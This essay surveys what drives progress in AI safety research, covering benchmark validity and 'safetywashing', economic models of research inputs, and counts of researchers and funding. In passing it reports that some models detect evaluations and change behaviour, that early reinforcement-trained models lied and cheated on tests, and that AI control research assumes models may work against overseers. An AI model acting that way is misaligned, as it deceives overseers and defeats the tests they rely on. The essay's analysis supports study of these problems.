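# Ideas, researchers and money: what drives progress in AI safety

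## What counts as progress, and what the inputs are

AI safety research is work to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Alignment, its best-known part, is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. The field had only a few people in the mid-2010s and now produces thousands of papers a year. Its members disagree about whether a shortage of good ideas, researchers or money now limits it. They would need a measure of progress and a list of its inputs to settle this, and they have not agreed on either.

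Definitions of AI safety also vary in scope. The research consultancy Arb Research, in its *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, includes technical work meant to stop future systems from having large unintended bad effects, but excludes misuse and policy. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) uses a much broader definition, and the largest group of papers it includes deals with noisy data and outliers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) falls between the two. Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev wrote it with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and it covers technical research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them once deployed, and preparing society for failures.

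Most of the work follows a few main lines. Training methods adjust a model's behaviour, often by rewarding outputs that people or other models rate highly. Evaluations test what a model can do and what it tends to do. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to learn how it produces its outputs. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors. AI control researchers assume that a model may be working against its overseers, and look for procedures that get useful work out of it anyway. Robustness researchers defend models against jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to get past safeguards. Theorists try to define notions such as agency precisely and to prove guarantees about how a system will behave.

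### Five measures of progress

Papers are the easiest output to count. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work, followed references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of the 2,783 papers they found. Their search ended in November 2023 and missed most preprints, company research and forum posts, which make up much of the field's output. Arb Research went through preprints and forum posts but concedes that it will "mostly capture legible work on legible problems". Counting papers also gives a minor variation the same weight as a method that every laboratory later uses.

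Cit

ations correct for that by weighting papers by the attention they attract. But people cite papers for many reasons. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's selection of the most-cited work on each type of risk includes the method of training language models on human feedback to follow instructions, which is as useful for building a product as for making it safe. Citations also rise as a field grows, even if its problems remain unsolved.

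A field with no agreed problems, methods or standards of success is usually called pre-paradigmatic. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, lets two teams compare methods without arguing about them. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, an essay in favour of such metrics, argues that without them a small group of thought leaders steers the field, and their limited time slows everyone else. One commenter on the essay objected that junior researchers should learn to understand misalignment, and that any proxy they are given to optimize is bound to be bad.

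The existing benchmarks give that commenter some support. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% test only for risks that were already defined, 79% rely on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harm. Pass rates also ignore how often a danger comes up. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones, but when the results are weighted by how common such requests are in real conversations, the estimated exposure is roughly six times higher for hateful content than for self-harm.

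A program can get a good score on some benchmarks without any skill. R-Judge is a benchmark on which a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct with the share of unsafe records caught. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1+π). On R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69, which beats five of the 21 models tested in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026). A newer problem is that some recent models recognize when they are being tested and change their behaviour, as the Singapore Consensus reports. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much of this in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

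Adoption by AI companies is closer to what matters, since a method protects people only if it is used. The record of adoption is thin in some areas. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production, though there may be unpublished cases. Adoption depends as much on a company's incentives as on the research. The Singapore Consensus holds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so in those cases the problem was a lack of adoption rather than a lack of knowledge.

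Everyone would like to measure progress by how much it reduces risk. But the gravest harms have no past record from which to compute a rate, so the available estimates are judgments. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher known for work on AI control, has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% given political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he considers risk "very elastic to how much people try". Nobody has measured that elasticity, which in economic terms would be the percentage change in risk that follows a 1% change in effort.

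### Why a safety score can rise without safety research

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that test whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. A model that has learned more facts will answer more of the questions correctly, even if nobody has worked on its honesty. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how common this is. The title is their term for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

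They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and medicine. From these they extracted the first principal component, the single weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. It accounted for about 70% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. For each safety benchmark, they then computed the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability, where 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order. The table gives some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

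| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in oversight experiments) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
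| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability. In one case the reason is visible in the algebra. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. Researchers often score this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. It splits into two parts:

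Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

Here c is the stated confidence and p is how often the model is right at that confidence. Only the first part concerns calibration. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, yet their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score but only 0.20 with the calibration error alone.

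These are correlations across existing models, so they could have other explanations. Developers that can afford large models can probably also afford more safety work, and that alone would make the two rankings agree. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is also better in that respect, even if the improvement came from greater capability. The finding matters for the question of inputs because it means a rising score may not be due to the people who were trying to raise it.

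Later studies have qualified the earlier findings without overturning them. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that share a safety label, such as refusal or bias, often ranked the models differently. Benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Ren and colleagues had warned in 2024 that one part of the BBQ bias test mainly measures capability. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was closer to reasoning tests than to other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

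Wang and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about all such figures. In their first seven models, two safety benchmarks seemed to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

There is also evidence that deliberate safety work does something that making models more capable does not. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, concludes that safety training made agents substantially less vulnerable than scaling alone would predict. Jan Leike, who leads alignment at the AI company Anthropic, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that early models trained heavily by reinforcement learning lied and cheated on tests. According to AEI's *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, new models' scores from an automated auditor improved markedly over 2025. The models also became more capable during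 that time, so the trend does not show whether safety work or greater capability caused the improvement. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay openly based on intuition, accepts that more capable models have been better aligned on several measures, but argues that the improvement is too small given the higher stakes.

### The inputs

An input is anything research uses. The usual argument is about three inputs: researchers' time, money and ideas. Researchers' time is measured in full-time equivalents, each of which is one person's full-time work or the same amount of part-time work. This unit hides large differences between people, especially in research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments to work on. Money mostly acts by buying other inputs, so adding a salary to the hours it paid for counts the same thing twice. Ideas are the concepts, methods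 and results that are already known.

Two other inputs are experimental compute, which is the computing power researchers use to run experiments, and the models they study. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, and studies that train models can need far more. Ren and colleagues tested systems that other organizations had trained. A researcher in 2015 with unlimited funds could not have found out whether chat models detect that they are being tested, because there were none to test. Some progress in safety therefore depended on progress in capability.

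The word "idea" can also mean either an input to research or a product of it. Desai and colleagues started with a scheme for checking psychological tests, published by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske in 1959, and produced a new procedure for checking whether an AI benchmark has the right label. Ren and colleagues' correlations were an output in 2024 and an input to both of the 2026 audits. Unlike an hour of someone's work, an idea can be reused, and any number of people can use it at once.

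### Shares and margins

*Safetywashing* lists in its credits who had the idea, who did the engineering and who supported the computing. The paper needed all three, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of it came from the idea. Economists call such inputs complements because each is worth little without the others, whereas substitutes can replace one another.

The share of progress credited to each input can depend on which input is counted first. Suppose each researcher produces one result a year with each usable method the field has. Ten researchers with one method produce 10 results a year. Some years later, twenty researchers with three methods produce 60, an increase of 50. If we count the extra researchers first, while there is still one method, they add 10 results and the new methods add 40. If we count the new methods first, they add 20 and the extra researchers add 30.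 The researchers' share is therefore 20% or 60%, depending on the order we choose. Averaging the two gives 40%, but that is only a convention. If the inputs were perfect substitutes, such as people and machines that each produced results alone, their outputs would add up and the shares would be clear.

The marginal question is what one more unit of an input would add now, and it does have an answer. In the example, one more researcher adds 3 results a year and one more method adds 20, so the method is the better purchase unless it costs more than about seven researchers.

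An input's marginal contribution can also differ sharply from its average contribution, which is everything it has added so far divided by its quantity. Suppose a field has 20 researchers and only enough computing power for 60 results a year. The average is still 3 results per researcher, but a twenty-first researcher would add nothing. Computing power is now the binding constraint, the input whose increase would raise output most. Even an accurate record of past contributions would not reveal that. The binding constraint can also lie outside research. For AI-generated sexual abuse material, the Singapore Consensus describes the science as comparatively mature and identifies the constraint as standardization, adoption and safeguards that are hard to remove.

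Which case applies depends on how inputs combine, and a formula for this is called a research production function. These models show what follows from their assumptions, so they are only as good as those assumptions. Counts of people, money and papers can show that inputs and outputs grew together, but not which caused which. Case histories trace where a method came from, but can't show what would have happened with fewer people or less money. The best evidence on marginal effects comes from natural experiments, in which an outside event changes one input for some researchers and not for others. The known cases are in other sciences, so applying them to AI safety takes judgment. Practitioners see today's shortages at first hand, though many have a stake in the answer. Experiments in which AI systems do the research can vary one input at a time, but they mostly need outcome-gradable problems,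 on which a fixed test can score any proposed solution. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose the ten alignment failures in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* because public benchmarks could already measure them.

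## Models that relate researchers, money and ideas to results

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research effort turns into technological progress. Economists first applied it to whole economies and later to single fields such as computer hardware, farming and medicine. Most newer models of research, including models of AI research, start from this equation and change one part of it.

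### The Jones law of motion

The equation is

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

Here A is the level of technology and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, so the left side is a growth rate, such as 2% a year. I is the research input, for example the number of researchers, and θ is a scaling constant. The effect of extra research effort depends on the two exponents.

The exponent λ is the elasticity of progress with respect to current effort. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Below 1, the rate less than doubles, usually because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β describes how earlier discoveries affect later ones. If β is above 0, growth slows as A rises, because researchers find the easier ideas first. A negative β would mean that each advance made the next one easier,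 which is conceivable in a young field that has just acquired good tools. The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains that if the input grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at r times that rate.

Researchers' time enters the equation through I, and existing ideas enter through A. Money has no symbol of its own. If a field's budget doubles and competition for staff raises salaries by 30%, the field can hire only 1.54 times as many people, and λ applies to that 1.54 rather than to the doubling of the budget.

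*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses λ = 0.75 to estimate how much AI could speed up research in general. The table compares this value with no duplication and with a much lower λ, chosen here only for illustration.

| λ | Speed of research with 2 times the researchers | Speed with 100 times the researchers | Researchers needed to double the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
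| 1 | 2 times | 100 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 32 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.25 | 1.19 times | 3.2 times | 16 times |

If λ were 0.25, raising θ by a fifth, for example by managing the existing staff better, would do as much as doubling the headcount.

There is little evidence for a λ of 0.75. MacAskill and Moorhouse take the figure from earlier work on economic growth, where it was itself an assumption. They call it conservative and point to some evidence that λ is above 0.5. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs. The economists Ekerdt and Wu argue that about half of the apparent duplication comes from a fall in average ability, since the most able people tend to enter research first. Better coordination could reduce duplication as a field grows, but it would not prevent this fall in ability.

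All the figures in the table are for the moment when the new researchers arrive. If β is positive, the gain then fades. For the whole economy, MacAskill and Moorhouse combine λ = 0.75 with β = 2.4, so r is about 0.31. With 4% more researchers each year, productivity grows by 1.25% a year. If the number of researchers doubled overnight and then kept growing at 4%, productivity growth would jump to 2.1%. But the faster progress would use up the easier ideas sooner, so growth would fall to 1.6% after 20 years and 1.4% after 50. In the long run, growth would return to 1.25%, and productivity would be 2^r, or 1.24, times as high as it would have been without the doubling.

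With the same numbers, each doubling of A divides its growth rate by 2^2.4, or 5.3, and the field needs about nine times as many researchers to restore the earlier rate. New recruits therefore speed up growth only temporarily when β is 2.4, whereas the increase would be permanent if β were 0. There is no reason to think that a figure for β from the whole economy fits AI safety.

### Researchers and computing power together

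A single input I hides the question of which input is scarce. Economists usually handle several inputs with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For researchers L and computing power K it is

F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F then replaces I in the Jones law. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, represents the importance of computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).

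The next table shows how total research effort, F, changes as the number of researchers grows and computing power stays fixed. Both inputs start at one unit and have equal weights.

| σ | 2 times the researchers | 100 times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | no limit |

The first column hardly varies with σ, so it is hard to estimate σ for a field whose mix of inputs has changed only modestly. For large changes, the result depends almost entirely on σ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that if σ is 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up AI software progress only about 30-fold, because they would run short of computing power for experiments. The research group Epoch AI, which Forethought quotes,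 knew of no good estimate of σ.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to supply one. They collected 27 yearly observations of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) from 2014 to 2024. Their method relies on prices. If a company minimizes its costs, then

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + a constant

where K is computing power for research, H is staff, w is the wage and p is the price of computing power. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company will use more of it per person, and the size of the shift reveals σ. The answer was 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

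Whitfill and Wu then counted near-frontier experiments, instead of raw computing power, as an input. An experiment on a small model may reveal little about a large one, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current models, and these become more expensive as the models grow. The change adds one term to the regression, the computing power used to train the company's models, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, researchers and experiments would be perfect complements, and extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

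Both results come from the same price history. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace people. But models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Measured by that price, the input was becoming more expensive while its share of spending grew, which is what happens when people cannot replace it.

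The data cannot settle which description is right. The first version uses better measurements. If it were correct, however, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing. Based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the data, although the second version is meant to estimate how companies respond when that number changes. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, calls the findings inconclusive. The figures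 also do not separate safety research from the companies' other work.

The formula also treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that complement one another (σ = 0.61), some of which AI systems can do while people have to do the rest. If AI did half of the tasks, even an unlimited supply of it could raise research output only about sixfold. If it did nine tenths, the limit would be more than 300-fold. In such a model, hiring helps most if the new people can do the tasks that are holding up the others.

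### Problems of unknown difficulty

The Jones law assumes that progress is a smooth quantity. But much of what AI safety researchers want is answers to questions of unknown difficulty. In 2014, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out what to expect from effort on such questions in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*.

Suppose a problem yields once total effort reaches some threshold D, and not before. We do not know D, even to the nearest factor of ten. A simple way to express this ignorance is to spread our belief evenly over the logarithm of D, between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. D is then as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. The chance that a total effort of z is enough is the share of the range that it covers:

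P(D ≤ z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Every doubling of z adds the same amount to this chance, so the expected returns are logarithmic. The value of one more unit of effort is the derivative, 1/(z ln(y/x)), which is inversely proportional to the effort already spent.

If a problem might need anything from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, the first 100 give a one-in-three chance of success, and the next 900 add another third. But if 1,000 researcher-years have passed without success, we know the problem needs more than that. The chance that one more researcher-year will solve it is then 1/(z ln(y/z)), where z is the effort so far and y is the upper limit of 10,000. This is 0.043% after 1,000 unsuccessful researcher-years and 0.22% after 100, so the chance falls by a factor of five as total effort grows tenfold.

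The calculation assumes that a solution exists. If the chance of that is only 40%, the value of working on the problem is 40% of what it would otherwise be, and a long run of failure should lower that estimate. Cotton-Barratt also notes that the logarithmic rule fails for a problem with a large routine part. If the routine work alone takes 1,000 researcher-years, the first few hundred have no chance of solving the problem.

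A companion essay by Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to a field with many problems. It assumes that their difficulties are spread over several powers of ten, that harder problems are no more valuable on average than easier ones, and that no single discovery outweighs the rest. There are then about as many problems of difficulty 10 to 100 as of difficulty 100 to 1,000. The two groups offer roughly the same total benefit, but the second takes ten times as much effort to solve. If researchers take the easiest problems first, each tenfold increase in effort adds about the same benefit, so total benefit again grows with the logarithm of effort. Choosing problems by their ratio of benefit to effort produces much the same curve.

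Returns to research stay fairly close to the logarithmic rule even when researchers know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Under the logarithmic rule, an extra unit of effort is worth a fifth as much after 1,000 units as after 200. If researchers divide their effort equally among the unsolved problems, it is worth about a quarter as much.

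This reasoning is closely related to the Jones law. If λ = 1, integrating the Jones equation shows that A^β rises in proportion to the total effort so far, apart from its starting value. The logarithm of A therefore grows with the logarithm of total effort, and each doubling of effort multiplies A by 2^(1/β). In both models, what a field gains from new work depends on how much work it has already done. A field that has had 100 researcher-years of work gains as much from the next 100 as an otherwise similar field that has had 10,000 gains from the next 10,000. This is the main theoretical reason to expect that adding people to a small field helps more than adding them to a large one.

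Some evidence supports the logarithmic rule, mostly from older sciences. If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, results should arrive at a constant rate, and *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015) reports that new drug approvals in the United States have roughly done so. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had inferred a logarithmic law from a steady flow of first-rate discoveries. AI safety may still be too young for the rule to apply. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the number of all contributors. The relation was logarithmic in mature fields but closer to a square root in new ones. A square root flattens more slowly, so late recruits to a young field would add more than the logarithmic rule predicts. It is unclear how well a count of first-rate contributors tracks progress.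 And if progress in AI safety depends on one discovery that matters far more than the others, the argument for whole fields does not apply, and the formula for a single problem is the better guide.

### When the work happens

None of the formulas so far limits how much work can happen at once, but some research has to be done in order. For example, researchers can't test whether a training method still works on the next generation of models until those models exist. If a line of research has five stages that must be done in order and each takes a year, it takes five years, however many people join.

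As a workforce grows, it can do the easily divided work first, and the remaining work becomes harder and harder to divide. MacAskill and Moorhouse model this by replacing the power I^λ with a logarithm of the number of researchers, scaled so that the elasticity today is still 0.75. Doubling the researchers then speeds up research 1.5 times instead of 1.68, while a hundredfold increase speeds it up 4.5 times instead of 32. With ten million times the research effort, which they consider possible once AI systems do the research, the speedup is 13 times instead of about 180,000. An estimate of λ from ordinary growth would not be enough to tell which of the two curves a field follows.

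Sequence is one of several reasons why the value of research depends on when it is done. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) gives several reasons to start early and one to wait, which Ord calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the less we know about its form, so early research may address the wrong risk, or the right one in the wrong way. Others might also have done the work anyway, or later tools might have made it easy. Ord thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

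Other kinds of work are more useful early. Finding out that a field is heading in the wrong direction helps more the sooner it happens. Training improves the work done in all the years that follow. Recruits can bring in others, so an hour spent recruiting early might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some work also has to be done in sequence, which Ord counts as another reason to begin early, but he is least certain of this effect because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. He concluded that the following decade should go mainly to choosing a direction and building up the field, with most of the direct research afterwards.

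The advice depended on how soon the risk would arrive. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers, and so assumed 25 to 35 years before most of the risk. If the risk comes much sooner, there is less to gain by waiting for a clearer view, recruits have fewer years to do enough work to justify the effort of finding them, and a five-stage project may already be late. Ord later added a point from Cotton-Barratt that also favours early research. If the danger comes sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it by then, and because of diminishing returns, each unit of their work will have counted for more.

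In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models similar forces over months instead of decades. An AI company in the model takes extra computing power for safety research from its paying customers. It should give safety research relatively more computing power early, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come. But it should give relatively more later if safety research becomes more productive fast enough, as it might if better AI models make better research assistants or better subjects to study.

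### Why the parameters are hard to estimate

Nobody has estimated λ or β for AI safety. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe, either. In Gan's scenario of rapid AI progress, the most advanced model, without protection, would be 57 times as dangerous as a proposed limit allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If a company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep danger within the limit without delaying development by more than a year.

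The assumed productivity and strength of diminishing returns both come from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, raising safety's share of computing power 20-fold speeds up learning only about 2.7 times, which corresponds to a λ of about a third. Both assumptions are inputs to Gan's calculation and not evidence about AI safety.

Estimation is difficult even with decades of data, partly because it is hard to decide what to count as the input. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who studied falling research productivity across the economy, considered using the price of artificial light, which has a long, reliable record. They gave up because they could not add up all the research that had lowered the price, which included work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. AI safety has the same difficulty, since some of its progress depended on better AI models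 that other people built. The output is just as hard to define. A measure of technology has to behave like A in the equation, and it is often unclear whether to use a score, its logarithm or its exponential.

Even when both measures are sound, researchers can estimate λ and β separately only if effort and achievement moved differently in some periods. In most fields, they rise together. If their logarithms have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of observations is the actual number multiplied by 1−ρ². For US productivity and the number of US researchers from 1948 to 2014, ρ is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this reduces 67 yearly observations to about three. At the same correlation, ten years of data on AI safety would provide the equivalent of about half an observation.

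When Erdil and colleagues fitted the law to the American figures, they obtained λ = 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and β = 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. They could not rule out λ = 0, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. That is hard to believe, but the grounds for doubting it have to come from other evidence. Assuming that λ is positive, they estimated the ratio of the two parameters, r, more precisely, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06. Estimates of r for software are higher. Tadepalli lists central values between 0.8 and 4, from studies of computer chess, computer vision and language models.

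Knowing r helps with long-run forecasts, but a funder who wants to predict the effect of doubling the staff this year needs to know λ. Suppose two fields both have r = 0.3, one with λ = 0.9 and β = 3 and the other with λ = 0.3 and β = 1. Doubling the researchers would immediately make progress 87% faster in the first field and 23% faster in the second, though the gain would fade sooner in the first.

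### Experiments on research budgets

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that existing data and assumptions are shakier than most people realize, and that the best way to get better evidence now is to run experiments that deliberately change the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list what AI companies could measure and publish. Their subject is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, but most of the list would also suit safety research. They ask for staff numbers broken down by seniority and by role (researcher or engineer), and for spending on experiments and on running AI systems as research assistants.

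Spending figures could show how much each input contributes to research, without any experiment. If a company divides its research budget as well as possible, the share spent on each input equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. For example, if a third of the money goes to salaries, 10% more staff would raise effort by about 3%. If the gain were larger, the company would already have moved money to salaries. This assumes that managers know what an extra researcher or hour of computing is worth. If they are wrong, the shares reflect only their beliefs, and a safety team with no agreed measure of its results has little chance to correct them.

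The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and compare what they produce. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest replacing the human staff with AI systems to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and twice both.

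The last of the three answers would give λ directly, since doubling every input multiplies speed by 2^λ. The other two would give some information about σ, though perhaps not enough. Suppose λ is 0.75, so that doubling both inputs raises speed by 68%, and the inputs have equal weight. Doubling only the researchers would then add nothing if the inputs were perfect complements, 24% if σ were 0.5, 33% if σ were 2 and 36% if they were perfect substitutes. A manager would notice if new staff achieved nothing because they had no computing power, but few could tell a 24% gain from a 33% gain. Yet with a hundred times the researchers, speed would be eight times as high if σ were 2 as if it were 0.5.

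## Counts of people, money and papers in AI safety since 2014

Figures on AI safety come from volunteers who list organisations, grants and papers, and from funders who announce their plans. No statistical office collects such figures. Each compiler defines the field differently, which can change a total severalfold.

### People

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2022 that about 300 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and 100 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put the numbers at about 600 and 500. If both estimates are right, technical staff grew by 26% a year.

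For the second count, McAleese listed 70 technical organisations and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and published output. Each final number was "an intuitive guess". The 67 organisations still active had 604 people. The UK AI Security Institute was the largest with 50, followed by Anthropic with 40 and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with 31. About 40% of the 604 people worked at organisations that started in 2023 or later.

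McAleese also drew a curve back to 2010, but it is unreliable for earlier years because it gives every organisation its 2025 size from the year it opened. Google DeepMind, for example, enters in 2010 with 30 safety researchers. One reader recalled at most 30 people doing such research in 2015, when the curve shows about 50, and McAleese agreed that the curve was too high. The remaining evidence is McAleese's two surveys, which are hard to compare because the later one covered more organisations. The figure for 2016 rose from under 50 in the first survey to over 100 in the second, partly because of the wider coverage and partly because the second survey applied 2025 sizes to past years. Another reader inferred from such revisions that the true number for 2025 was probably 50% to 100% higher than McAleese's count, or 900 to 1,200 people.

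Many of the people missing from McAleese's count probably work in companies and universities. McAleese counted only 90 people across Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, because the count covers teams that work full-time on safety and leaves out staff who sometimes contribute. The 15 university groups on the list have about 130 people. A member of one of them, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, estimated its technical staff at 18 instead of the 10 listed, and said that many academics do safety research without using the label. On this view, more people work on AI safety than McAleese counted, because the count covers only AI safety organisations.

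The non-technical count may be too high for some organizations. It includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where one staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. It also includes 50 people at the European AI Office, which opened in 2024. The increase from 100 to 500 therefore reflects both new hiring and a wider definition.

There is no comparable count for 2026. According to an April 2026 review of hiring in the field, 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to finish research fellowships that year, more than three times the number of technical staff McAleese had counted. Fellowships usually last a few months, and not all fellows stay in the field, so adding the two numbers would not give the size of the workforce.

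### Money

The largest private funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations). Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

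It gives two main reasons. Its leadership now thinks AI could transform the world within a few years, and it expects other donors to give large sums, so it wants organisations to grow in time to use that money well. It also encourages the groups it funds to ask for more computing power and higher salaries, so the number of researchers will grow by less than the budget.

A commitment is a promise to pay, often over several years. Redwood Research, which works on AI control, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three. The largest award, $160 million, goes to Resolution, a new alignment organisation. If a funder replaced one-year grants with three-year grants of the same annual size, its commitments in the first year would triple while its yearly payments stayed the same. Coefficient Giving is expanding, but its spending in 2026 may not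 have risen as steeply as its commitments.

The total depends just as much on what counts as AI safety. For 2024, Open Philanthropy's grants database lists about $28 million for technical safety, though the funder has elsewhere put the figure at about $50 million. Adding security and fieldbuilding gives the $168 million. Older figures cover technical safety alone, so they cannot simply be joined to the new series. They start at $1.2 million in 2015 and reach $43 million in 2017, of which $30 million was a single grant to OpenAI.

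Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares 13 funders. Manifund runs a website where people propose projects and donors fund them publicly. The bulletin's 2026 figures, as of November 1, are of quite different kinds.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | 2026, $ million | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Expected commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate; no list of grants published |
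| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target, since removed from its website |
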